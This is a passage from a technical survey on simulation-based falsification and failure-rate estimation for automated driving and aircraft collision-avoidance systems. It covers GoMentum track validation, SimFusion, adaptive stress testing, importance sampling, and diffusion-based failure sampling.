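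*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) separates avoidability from responsibility. A failure is avoidable if a proper reaction would have prevented it, and the car is responsible if it was at least partly at fault. A failure can be avoidable even when the car is not responsible, since a careful driver avoids many crashes that would have been someone else's fault. Li and colleagues test for responsibility, counting a crash only if the car hits a vehicle ahead or fails to yield to one with the right of way.

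Ghazal and colleagues test for avoidability. They examine the last two seconds before impact and call the collision avoidable if, at any moment, the car had at least 5 metres of space to one side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance,

v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5,

where v is its speed in metres per second, 6.5 is the assumed maximum deceleration and 1.5 metres is a margin. At 20 metres per second, the stopping distance is 32.3 metres. A stationary obstacle two seconds ahead is 40 metres away, so the collision counts as avoidable. But the formula allows no time to react. Half a second of delay would add 10 metres and reverse the verdict.

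The test also counts some crashes as avoidable when the car was not at fault. If another vehicle hits the car from behind on an otherwise empty road, the crash meets the condition because the road ahead is clear, although braking would only make things worse. The test classed 39.8% of the collisions as avoidable in one set-up and 80.3% in another, where the car had a different speed policy. Ghazal and colleagues call the measure weak evidence that a scene exposes a correctable fault.

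*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) instead counts a collision as avoidable only if both the camera and the laser scanner detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames (three seconds). A controller that drives the same scene without crashing would be more convincing evidence that the collision was avoidable. The 2021 review mentions one method that uses controller synthesis to find avoidable failures, and another that searches for collisions the car narrowly fails to avoid.

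### Many failures with one cause

A fuzzer can also report the same fault many times. SafePlanner ran 20,635 tests and recorded 520 hazardous behaviours, including long unexplained stops as well as collisions. Kim and colleagues sorted them into 156 cases using Apollo's internal messages and the simulator's data, then traced these to 15 causes. One cause accounted for 50 of the 520. Apollo would not plan a lane change if the centres of the two lanes were more than 3.8 metres apart, and on this map they were 3.88 metres apart. The team patched four of the 15 faults, and the failures those four had caused disappeared.

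Many tools therefore reward scenes that differ from earlier ones, or at least measure how different their scenes are. Ghazal and colleagues describe each scene as a set of entries, one for every vehicle at every step, with its position and speed band. The distance between two scenes is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct entries that both contain. If two scenes have four entries each and share three, they have five distinct entries in total, so the distance is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. The average distance between scenes was 0.547, the highest of the methods compared, but the comparison did not include a search designed for diversity.

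SafePlanner's 520 failures had 15 causes, so different scenes don't necessarily reveal different faults. Counting causes is more informative than counting failures, but it requires manual work and readable messages from the software, which a neural driving policy doesn't provide. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that two collisions with the same score may have different causes, such as late recognition of another car or unstable steering. The tool records which parts of the image influenced the policy, how certain the policy was and how steady its control was. A vision-language model uses these records to diagnose the weakness, and a language model then proposes scenes that target it.

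### Conflicts between rules

In some scenes a car can obey one rule only by breaking another, and a single score may not show which rule it broke. At the ScenicRules junction where the two cars collided, the car under test swerved off the drivable area and onto the wrong side of the road in another run of the same program. A search for collisions would ignore this second run. Counting broken rules would not distinguish the two runs, because each broke three. The error value does distinguish them, because it gives the collision more weight than all the lower-ranked rules combined.

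The ranking is a judgement, so Chang and colleagues compared it with people's preferences between pairs of driving paths in 92 scenes. It matched those preferences 80.9% of the time, close to the rate of about 84% at which individual annotators typically agreed with the group's preference. In one scene where the ranking did not match people's preferences, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The ranking placed swerving to keep a distance above holding course, while most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The right order of the rules may therefore depend on who is at fault.

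The wording of a rule also affects which path is preferred. When the team counted a car as on the wrong side of the road only if its centre was there, the preferred path changed in 69 comparisons.

Ranked rules also make the search harder, because the error value changes only when a run breaks a different set of rules. Otherwise it is flat, as it is for the gear requirements of the transmission benchmark. The separate violation score for each rule can help guide the search. The score for leaving the road starts with the area of the car outside the drivable surface. That area stops growing once the whole car has left, so Chang and colleagues add the square of the car's distance from the road.

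## A pedestrian crossing: whether simulated failures happen on a test track

Almost all the failures described so far happened only in simulators, and some may have been caused by flaws in the simulator rather than in the system under test. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) examined how many simulated failures would also happen in reality. They searched a digital copy of a test track for failures, then repeated some of the tests on the real track.

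The track was part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. The team drove around it collecting laser scans and photographs, which they turned into a 3D model detailed enough to include cracks in the road. The real car, a Lincoln MKZ, ran Apollo 3.5, a January 2019 version of Baidu's driving software. Apollo also drove the simulated car.

### 1,294 simulations and seven tests

In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road. The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres at 1 metre per second, hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds, then walks on. These three ranges make up Θ, and a Scenic program samples uniformly from them.

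The specification requires the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, measured from centre to centre. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, and its side is 0.95 metres from its centre. A pedestrian just inside the limit is therefore about 40 centimetres from the bumper if they are in front of the car, but about a metre and a half from its side if they are beside it.

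The team ran 1,294 random simulations, and 2% violated the specification. They plotted the results and chose seven tests. Two had failed in simulation (F1 and F2), three had passed but lay close to failures in Θ (M1 to M3), and two had passed and had only safe neighbours (S1 and S2). The team left out a group of failures with long start delays because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce them.

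On the track, a motor pulled a platform carrying a pedestrian dummy across the road. The platform couldn't start by itself after a set delay, so a person triggered it when a countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs.

| Test | Start delay (s) | Walk (m) | Hesitation (s) | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
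|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 10.54 | 4.50 | 2.67 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 11.53 | 4.24 | 2.93 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 8.50 | 4.23 | 2.13 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 8.77 | 5.02 | 1.96 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 9.97 | 4.92 | 1.03 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 7.64 | 6.88 | 2.85 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
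| S2 | 8.39 | 6.33 | 2.50 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

### What 23 track runs can settle

Five of the eight track runs in which the simulator had predicted a failure were unsafe. In one of them, the first run of F1, the car braked, repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and then hit it. Fourteen of the 15 runs that the simulator had predicted to be safe were safe.

With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 24% to 91% for 5 out of 8 runs and from about 68% to 99.8% for 14 out of 15. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent when many repeat the same test. It's safer to compare the seven tests. The two predicted failures had the two highest failure rates on the track, which would happen by chance one time in 21 if the simulator's predictions were worthless. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that the simulator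 can identify dangerous tests, but it provides little evidence about how often its predictions are correct.

More track runs would help, but it would take 299 independent runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of the cases predicted to be safe are safe on the track. At GoMentum's pace, those runs would take eight people about 12 days.

Settings predicted to be safe matter because there are so many of them. If the track results held for all of Θ, the 2% of settings that fail in simulation would produce a real failure in 1.25% of random tests (2% × 5/8), and the other 98% would do so in 6.5% (98% × 1/15). Most real failures would come from settings that passed in simulation. This probably overstates the problem, since 10 of the 15 runs came from tests that the team deliberately chose close to failures. But it shows that a simulator can be useful for choosing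 track tests and still provide only weak evidence that the other settings are safe.

The unsafe run among the predicted safe cases came from M3. In simulation, M3 had the second-largest margin of the seven tests, larger than that of S1. The risk showed up in failures at nearby settings rather than in M3's robustness value, so choosing track tests by ρ alone would have missed this case.

### The gap between the two sets of runs

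To measure how far the simulator was from reality, Fremont and colleagues used the track recordings to work out when the dummy had actually moved, then simulated each test five more times with those values. They could do this for the four runs with accurate position logs.

They compared the car's paths in two ways. The *Skorokhod distance* measures the worst mismatch between two paths, in metres or seconds. The distance is 1 if the paths are identical except for one point that is a metre off, or a one-second delay throughout. *Dynamic time warping* (DTW) matches up corresponding points and, in the version used here, averages the distance between them, so a single mismatched point barely affects the result.

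| Track run | Skorokhod, track to simulation | Skorokhod, between simulations | DTW, track to simulation | DTW, between simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| F1, run 1 | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The label S3 is presumably a misprint, since none of the seven tests has that name.

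With a limit on the Skorokhod distance, a guarantee proved in simulation would in principle carry over to the road, as long as the simulated margin was larger than the possible mismatch. But the smallest mismatch was about 5, and the largest simulated margin in the seven tests was 3.45 metres, so Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator is not accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

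Some of the mismatch has known causes. In the simulator, Apollo would not start from the car's real starting position, so the team moved the starting position slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modeled a slight uphill slope inaccurately. Other possible causes, such as small differences between the simulated and real images that the neural networks process, are much harder to measure.

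Two runs can also differ in safety when the average distance between them is small. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example based on a recorded drive at 100 km/h. A car that stays in its lane but slows to 70 km/h averages 18.75 metres from the recorded positions, while one that swerves 1.8 metres and leaves the permitted driving area averages 0.90 metres.

The team also replayed the six unsafe track runs to see what Apollo had perceived and planned. They attribute the collision to perception, because Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In one run of F2, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four runs, the planner kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and passing first. F1 and F2 each failed for two different reasons, although each scenario's intended parameters were the same in every run.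 The diagnosis covers only the track runs, so we don't know whether the simulated failures had the same causes, even where the outcomes matched.

### When the same setting gives different results

The LGSVL simulator is deterministic, so the five repeated simulations should have been identical. They differed because of Apollo or the way it exchanges messages with the simulator. In the two runs with the largest relative differences, the Skorokhod distance between simulations was more than half the distance between the simulations and the track run.

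This breaks the assumption that each θ has a single robustness value. Suppose a setting fails in half of its runs, as F1 did on the track. A search that simulates it once has an even chance of recording it as safe, and most searches never retest a setting. Four runs would give a 94% chance of seeing at least one failure. If a setting fails in only 10% of its runs, a 95% chance of seeing a failure takes 29 runs. At 29 runs per setting, a budget of 1,500 simulations would cover only about 50 settings.

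Randomness also makes some settings look worse than they are. Suppose 1,000 settings all have an average margin of 2 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.7 metres between runs. If each is run once, the lowest result will typically be around −0.3 metres, so the search will report a counterexample. The violation did happen in simulation, but that setting is no more dangerous than the other 999. It will pass about 998 of every 1,000 replays, so a crew trying to reproduce the violation on a track would probably not see it.

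Variation between runs also affects methods that rank candidates, such as CMA-ES, because the order of two candidates is mostly luck if they differ by less than that variation. One remedy is to repeat the promising candidates and minimise their average ρ. Another is to search for the highest probability of failure. Bayesian optimisation can include the variation in its statistical model. Fremont and colleagues suggest choosing track tests that vary little between runs, since these are more likely to be reproducible, and treating large variation as a possible sign that the driving software is too sensitive. Adversarial training usually avoids the problem, because a network with fixed weights and no random components gives the same loss each time.

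### SimFusion: choosing a simulator for each test

Repeating detailed simulations takes a lot of computing time. *Multi-fidelity testing* reduces it by running many of the tests in a fast, simplified simulator and saving the detailed one for cases where the fast result may be wrong. This can free up some computing time for repeats, though it doesn't remove randomness. Robustness values from the fast simulator are provisional.

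*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) applies this to two driving systems that also run on real research vehicles. For Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator is CARLA, which simulates the laser scanner and the car's physics. The fast one gives the software the position of every obstacle and computes the car's motion with a simple formula. For the motion planner FrenetiX, the detailed simulator is BeamNG.tech and the fast one is the two-dimensional CommonRoad. A test in the fast simulator takes between a quarter and just over half as long as one in the detailed simulator.

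SimFusion works as follows:

1. Run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and record whether they agree on pass or fail.
2. Train a classifier to predict from the scenario parameters how likely the two are to agree.
3. Start an evolutionary search. If the predicted probability of agreement for a new scenario is above 0.8, run it in the fast simulator. Otherwise, run it in the detailed one.
4. Use the resulting scores to breed the next scenarios, whichever simulator they came from.
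5. Afterwards, confirm failures from the fast simulator in the detailed one.

SimFusion's classifier only has to predict whether a more detailed simulation would change the verdict. This is easier than predicting how the whole car will behave, which a surrogate model has to do.

In the sample of 592 scenarios, the simulators agreed 78.5% of the time for Autoware and 62.3% for FrenetiX, almost always that the run was safe. For each system, both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. That is about 7% of the scenarios in which at least one simulator reported a failure for Autoware, and about 4% for FrenetiX. According to the paper, the fast simulator mostly erred by missing failures, but the reported precision and recall imply that false alarms were more common.

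Each figure in the next table is the number of confirmed failures per search, averaged over six searches. Each search ran for a fixed time, from 2.5 to 6 hours depending on the scenario. The surrogate method skips a simulation when it can predict the result with high confidence.

| Scenario | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware, pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
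| Autoware, another car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| FrenetiX, lane change in traffic | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate method. Speed explains little of this gain for Autoware, because SimFusion ran only 14% more tests than the detailed-only search in the pedestrian scenario and 5% fewer in the cut-in scenario.

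Sorokin and colleagues' control experiment suggests that the classifier accounts for the smaller part of SimFusion's gain over using only the detailed simulator, although they credit the classifier for the gain. SimFusion's advantage over a version that chooses randomly between the two simulators was 17% for Autoware and 22% for FrenetiX. By these figures, random mixing provides about 70% of the gain. One possible reason, which the paper also mentions, is that the two simulators score the same scenarios differently, so a search that uses both is less likely to get stuck.

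The savings are also smaller than they look. SimFusion used 31% fewer detailed simulations during its searches, but that figure excludes the confirmation runs. In the pedestrian scenario, it reported 1,481 confirmed failures after 1,447 detailed simulations, so at least some failures needed an extra run. Collecting the training data took another 7.4 hours. Spread over six searches, this raised the time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. With only one search, it would be about 152 seconds, compared with 142 for the detailed simulator alone.

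In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion found more failures than the detailed simulator, and they covered more of the groups into which the team sorted the failures (94%, compared with 60%). But SimFusion's failures were spread much less evenly across the groups, so many of the extra ones were probably near-repeats.

Passes in SimFusion's fast simulator also need to be treated with caution. When the team reran a sample of the passed tests in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% failed for FrenetiX. The detailed simulator only approximates the road, and the study included no track tests, so its "confirmed" failures are failures that recurred in CARLA or BeamNG.tech.

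### Simulators built from recorded drives

Another way to narrow the gap is to build the simulator from recordings of real streets. *3D Gaussian splatting* represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs, which an algorithm adjusts until the rendered images match the recorded photographs. The simulator can then render the scene from positions the camera never occupied.

The driving benchmark NAVSIM uses this method to render views from different positions, headings and speeds before a test begins. It gives more weight to the views the driving policy is most likely to reach. This shows how the policy would recover from small deviations without simulating a whole drive. AlpaSim, another simulator that reconstructs scenes with neural rendering, runs a full closed loop. With NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab, KE:SAI is organising a public challenge that uses AlpaSim to test driving policies on thousands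 of unpublished scenes from ten countries.

Realistic images should reduce perception errors that occur only in simulation, but they don't correct errors in how the simulator models the car's physics or other people's reactions. A falsifier also tends to move the scene away from what the camera recorded, and the reconstruction has the least data there. The challenge compares policies within simulation, so we can't tell from its scores alone how many of the failures would happen on a road.

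### How regulators treat simulated evidence

Regulators now accept simulation as part of the evidence for an automated vehicle if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. On 7 October 2026, the international standards body ISO published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments (ISO, 2026). According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme examines how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. It covers closed-loop simulation and open-loop tests, in which the system's outputs do not affect what it observes next. It does not validate individual models, such as a laser scanner model, or assess how well the automated system drives.

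The specification supports two sets of United Nations rules, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 gives countries common requirements to adopt in their own law. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and that their virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

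Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation then takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

A proposed amendment from June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The European Commission has proposed an explanation of the rules that would allow virtual tests of a manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs notes that such tests should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

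The European Union has had its own approval rules for automated driving since 2022. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that these rules never resolve the uncertainty before approval. They rely increasingly on road tests and on monitoring after sale, which in Eriksson's view makes the public the subjects of a continuing experiment. The new UN rules also require monitoring after deployment, so this criticism may apply to them. But monitoring can reveal failures that did not occur in the simulator or on the track.

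Officials are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other UN vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels and safety margins among the open questions. GoMentum's test M3 shows how difficult it may be to set such a margin. The car had 3.35 metres to spare in simulation but came more than half a metre too close in one of three track runs.

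## Aircraft collision avoidance and highway traffic: likely failures and failure rates

A search that allows any disturbance can almost always force a failure, for example by making an oncoming driver swerve into the car's lane at the last moment. Engineers need a probability model p(θ), which ordinary falsification omits, to find the most likely failures or estimate how often a system fails. Adversarial training also omits this model. Its inner solver can pick any change within the limit ε, however improbable, so the limit serves as a very crude probability model.

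### Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searched for likely failures of a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Its predecessor, TCAS, was already standard on large aircraft. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

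The simulation runs for up to 50 one-second steps. At each step, the search influences the turns, climbs and speed changes that the pilots make on their own. A statistical model learned from US radar data gives the probability density p(x | s) of each movement x in the current situation s. The simulated pilots always obey ACAS X advisories, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one.

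The most likely failure is the sequence of movements that ends in a near mid-air collision and has the largest product of densities. Adaptive stress testing treats the search for it as a reinforcement-learning problem with three rewards:

- log p(x | s) at every ordinary step
- a bonus if the run ends in a failure
- minus the miss distance if it doesn't.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying densities, so the most likely failing run has the highest total. The miss distance guides the search until it finds a failure, but its units affect which run scores higher. Suppose one run fails with a log-likelihood of −40, and another misses by 300 feet with a log-likelihood of −20. With a bonus of zero and distances in feet, the failure scores −40 and the miss scores −320. With distances in nautical miles, the miss scores about −20.05, which is higher than the failure's score, so the bonus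 for failing would have to be larger.

ACAS X came as a compiled program that conceals its internal state, so the search couldn't save a situation and return to it. Lee and colleagues let it choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator instead. A seed fixes the random draw at one step, and replaying the same list of seeds leads back to the same situation. Monte Carlo tree search then works as follows:

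1. Start at the beginning of the encounter. In each situation already in the tree, choose the seed with the highest Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the average reward that followed this seed, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often it has visited the situation, and c sets how strongly the search favours neglected seeds.
2. Add a new random seed from time to time. The limit is about 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds, or 25 after 100 visits.
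3. On reaching a new situation, add it to the tree and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the path and remember the best run so far.

Similar seeds don't produce similar movements, so the search can't adjust a manoeuvre slightly, as CMA-ES would. It can only learn which early draws lead to dangerous situations. But every draw comes from the pilot model, so wild manoeuvres are rare from the start.

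### What the search found

The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters with 2,000 runs per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters with 1,000 runs per encounter. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain random simulation found none in the same computing time as the search. The starting positions were chosen to make a conflict likely, and the search then picked the pilots' movements, so the 18% and 25% are not failure rates.

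In several two-aircraft failures, the planes crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so a plane that ACAS X had told to climb began its climb from below the other. In others, a pilot turned unusually fast, flew against the advisory before obeying it, or suddenly accelerated towards the other plane just before passing it. Lee and colleagues consider such behaviour very rare in practice. Sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than the pilot model predicts, because ACAS X also alerts pilots early to nearby traffic and the simulation ignores the effect of those alerts. The "most likely" failure is therefore the most likely only under the pilot model.

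The three-aircraft search found a design fault in ACAS X. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that determine which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go around it. In some encounters all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and ACAS X gave them all the same climb rate to follow, so they came together without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

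Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side on the same seeds and rewarded failures that occurred in only one of them. In 2,700 starting encounters, ACAS X alone failed in 10 and TCAS alone in 22. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary warnings, but one of its failures shows that this leaves less time to react when planes are climbing or descending fast.

These counts suggest that ACAS X is safer than TCAS, but they can't be used to estimate how much safer, because the search was designed to find failures. The difference can be estimated with random simulation. Lee and colleagues reprint Federal Aviation Administration figures from 75 million simulated encounters, in which the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.0436% with TCAS and 0.0363% with ACAS X. Few driving simulators are fast enough for that many runs.

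### Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

Let P be the probability of failure. A random simulation counts as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so its variance is P(1 − P), and the average of N simulations has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/N). Dividing by P gives the relative standard error, which is close to 1/√(NP) when P is small. To bring it down to r, a tester needs about

N = 1/(P r²)

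simulations. If P is 1 in 100,000 and r is 10%, N is 1/(0.00001 × 0.01), or 10 million. Those 10 million runs would contain about 100 failures.

*Importance sampling* reduces this number by drawing scenarios from a different distribution q(θ), in which failures are more common. To correct for the change, each failing run counts as p(θ)/q(θ) instead of 1. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by N. On average it equals P, provided that q can produce every failure that p can.

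Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one run out of 1,000, 1% of these cut-ins cause a crash, and nothing else does. The crash probability P is then 1 in 100,000. If a tester simulates a cut-in in half of all runs, each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 100,000 runs there will be about 50,000 cut-ins and 500 crashes, which gives an estimate of 500 × 0.002/100,000, or 1 in 100,000. The relative standard error is about 4.5%. Plain sampling would need 50 million runs to match that precision.

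The estimate can be far off if q gives too little probability to some of the failures. Suppose crashes can also happen without a cut-in, and the tester simulates a cut-in in 99.9% of runs. A crash in one of the remaining runs has a weight of 999. In a sample of 100,000 runs, that crash adds about 0.01 to the estimate, a thousand times the P of the example. If no such crash turns up, the estimate is too low, and the tester can't tell from the data. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare failures of language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

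The ideal q contains only failures, in proportion to their probability under p. Every weight would then equal P, and a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this distribution without already knowing P, but the *cross-entropy method* approximates it in stages:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current q, which starts out equal to p, and simulate them.
2. Select the most dangerous ones, for example the worst 1%, even if none is a failure yet.
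3. Refit q to the selected scenarios, giving each the weight p(θ)/q(θ) so that likely scenarios count for more.
4. Repeat until the selected scenarios are real failures, then draw a fresh sample from the final q and compute the estimate.

Without the weights in the third step, this method would only search for low ρ and would move q towards the most dangerous scenarios, however improbable they were.

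### Dangerous events on a simulated highway

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a car on a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with five other vehicles. The scenario parameters included each vehicle's starting position, direction and speed, as well as 404 weights of a neural network that controlled how the other drivers behaved. The team learned p for these weights by training several networks to imitate drivers in recorded traffic. They counted an event as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

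Under the learned distribution q, other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove 20% faster. Sampling from q produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The table shows how this affected the estimated probability at the strictest threshold for a car that uses a laser scanner to drive.

| Method | Simulations in the estimate | Estimate per million | Standard error per million |
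|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Plain sampling | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

With the same number of samples, the cross-entropy estimate is more precise. But the table leaves out the 500,000 simulations (100 rounds of 5,000) used to learn q. Plain sampling with all 600,000 simulations would have been more precise, with a standard error of about 5 per million. The cross-entropy method did better on a second car, which drives by camera and whose simulations run about 15 times slower. Learning q took only 20,000 simulations for that car, and at the strictest threshold plain sampling would have needed at least 2.5 times as many simulations as the cross-entropy method used in total to reach the same standard error.

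The cross-entropy estimates may also be too low. O'Kelly and colleagues report results at four thresholds for each car, and in seven of the eight cases the cross-entropy estimate is lower than the estimate from the largest plain sample. In two of those cases, the gap is about two and a half standard errors. The eight comparisons are not independent because the thresholds overlap, but under-coverage would produce this pattern. Any error in the model of normal traffic is additional, and running more simulations can't reduce it.

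### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

The cross-entropy method needs a score that distinguishes a near miss from an uneventful run. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) wanted a method that works when the only result is "failed" or "did not fail". One of their test systems was a simulated humanoid trained to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell once in 110,000 episodes in the median case, so collecting enough falls to learn their causes would have taken far longer than training.

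Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, and the training records included those falls. The team trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure f(x) from the starting condition x and the agent's stage of training. To find a failure, they drew a set of random starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest f, and repeated this until the agent failed.

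To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting conditions from the normal distribution and accepted each with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted probability of failure from start x. A start with f(x) = 1% has a 10% chance of being accepted, and one with f(x) = 0.01% has a 1% chance. The estimate weights each failure by 1/√f(x), with a constant that corrects for the overall acceptance rate. The square root is the best choice when chance also affects each run's outcome, because sampling in proportion to f(x) would give too much weight to the occasional failure from a start that looked safe.

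| | Driving simulator | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. The paper reports a median reduction of 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. With the time to train the predictor included, finding a failure was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. The last two rows give the number of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The reductions there are only 14-fold and 34-fold, because estimating the rate requires covering every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first.

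The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final one. If a new weakness appears late in training, the predictor has few examples of it and may rate those situations as safe. Uesato and colleagues could rule out a serious error in their experiments because they had measured the true failure rates with millions of random episodes. That isn't possible where the method is most needed. They suggest also running random tests, and using the random estimate if those tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help with a weakness too rare for random tests to find. An outside tester may not have the training records the predictor learns from.

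The simplest way to use old failures is to rerun the final agent from every start that made it fail in training. One of the five humanoid agents no longer fell from any of these starts but still fell from others, so it had learned to handle the cases it had practised without losing the underlying weakness.

### Sampling failures with generative models

The cross-entropy method usually fits a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, which suits one cluster of failures but not several unrelated ones. A *diffusion model* is a neural network that turns random noise into samples from a complicated distribution by removing the noise step by step. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) introduced DiFS, which repeatedly samples disturbances from such a model, simulates them and retrains the model on those with the lowest robustness. On five problems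 with up to 1,200 dimensions, its samples matched the true distribution of failures better than those from earlier methods.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to varying starting situations. In the simulations, a car crosses a junction while sensor errors distort the measured position and speed of one other vehicle. To learn what the true failures look like, the team ran plain simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks, including 707 million for the rarest case. Coverage in the table measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the variety of true failures the samples capture.

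| Other vehicle comes from | True failure rate | Failures among diffusion samples | Failures among cross-entropy samples | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | – |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 0.076% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Except in the southern case, the diffusion model's main advantage is the variety of failures it finds rather than their number. It still missed more than half of the variety in the western case. Training took 16 to 90 hours per direction, compared with about 32 for the cross-entropy method.

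In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested DiFS and adaptive stress testing on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the search adds errors to that vehicle's perceived position. Random errors caused no collision in 2,000 runs, which only shows that the collision rate is probably below 0.15%. After 1,000 training runs for each method, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs and DiFS in about 3%.

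The failures from adaptive stress testing were far less likely, however, with an average log-likelihood of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for DiFS. With natural logarithms, every difference of 2.3 is a factor of ten in likelihood. The failures from adaptive stress testing also resembled one another, while those from DiFS were more diverse. Adaptive stress testing is supposed to find the most likely failure, but here it found a pattern that reliably caused collisions and did too little to make that pattern more likely. Warner and colleagues note that it even shifted the perceived position in the wrong direction before the shift that caused the crash. DiFS cost more per collision, at about 52 cents of computing time compared with 2 cents. Avoiding four of its nine collisions would have required harder braking than the truck is capable of, and the team attributes the other five to the planner.

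Neither Wang's team nor Warner's used its samples to estimate a failure rate, which would require a weight p/q for every sample. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) connects the two tasks in theory by showing that steering a diffusion model with predicted robustness values is a form of importance sampling. It also shows that this steering makes failures more frequent if the predictions rank scenarios well enough.

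### From test scenarios to a crash rate

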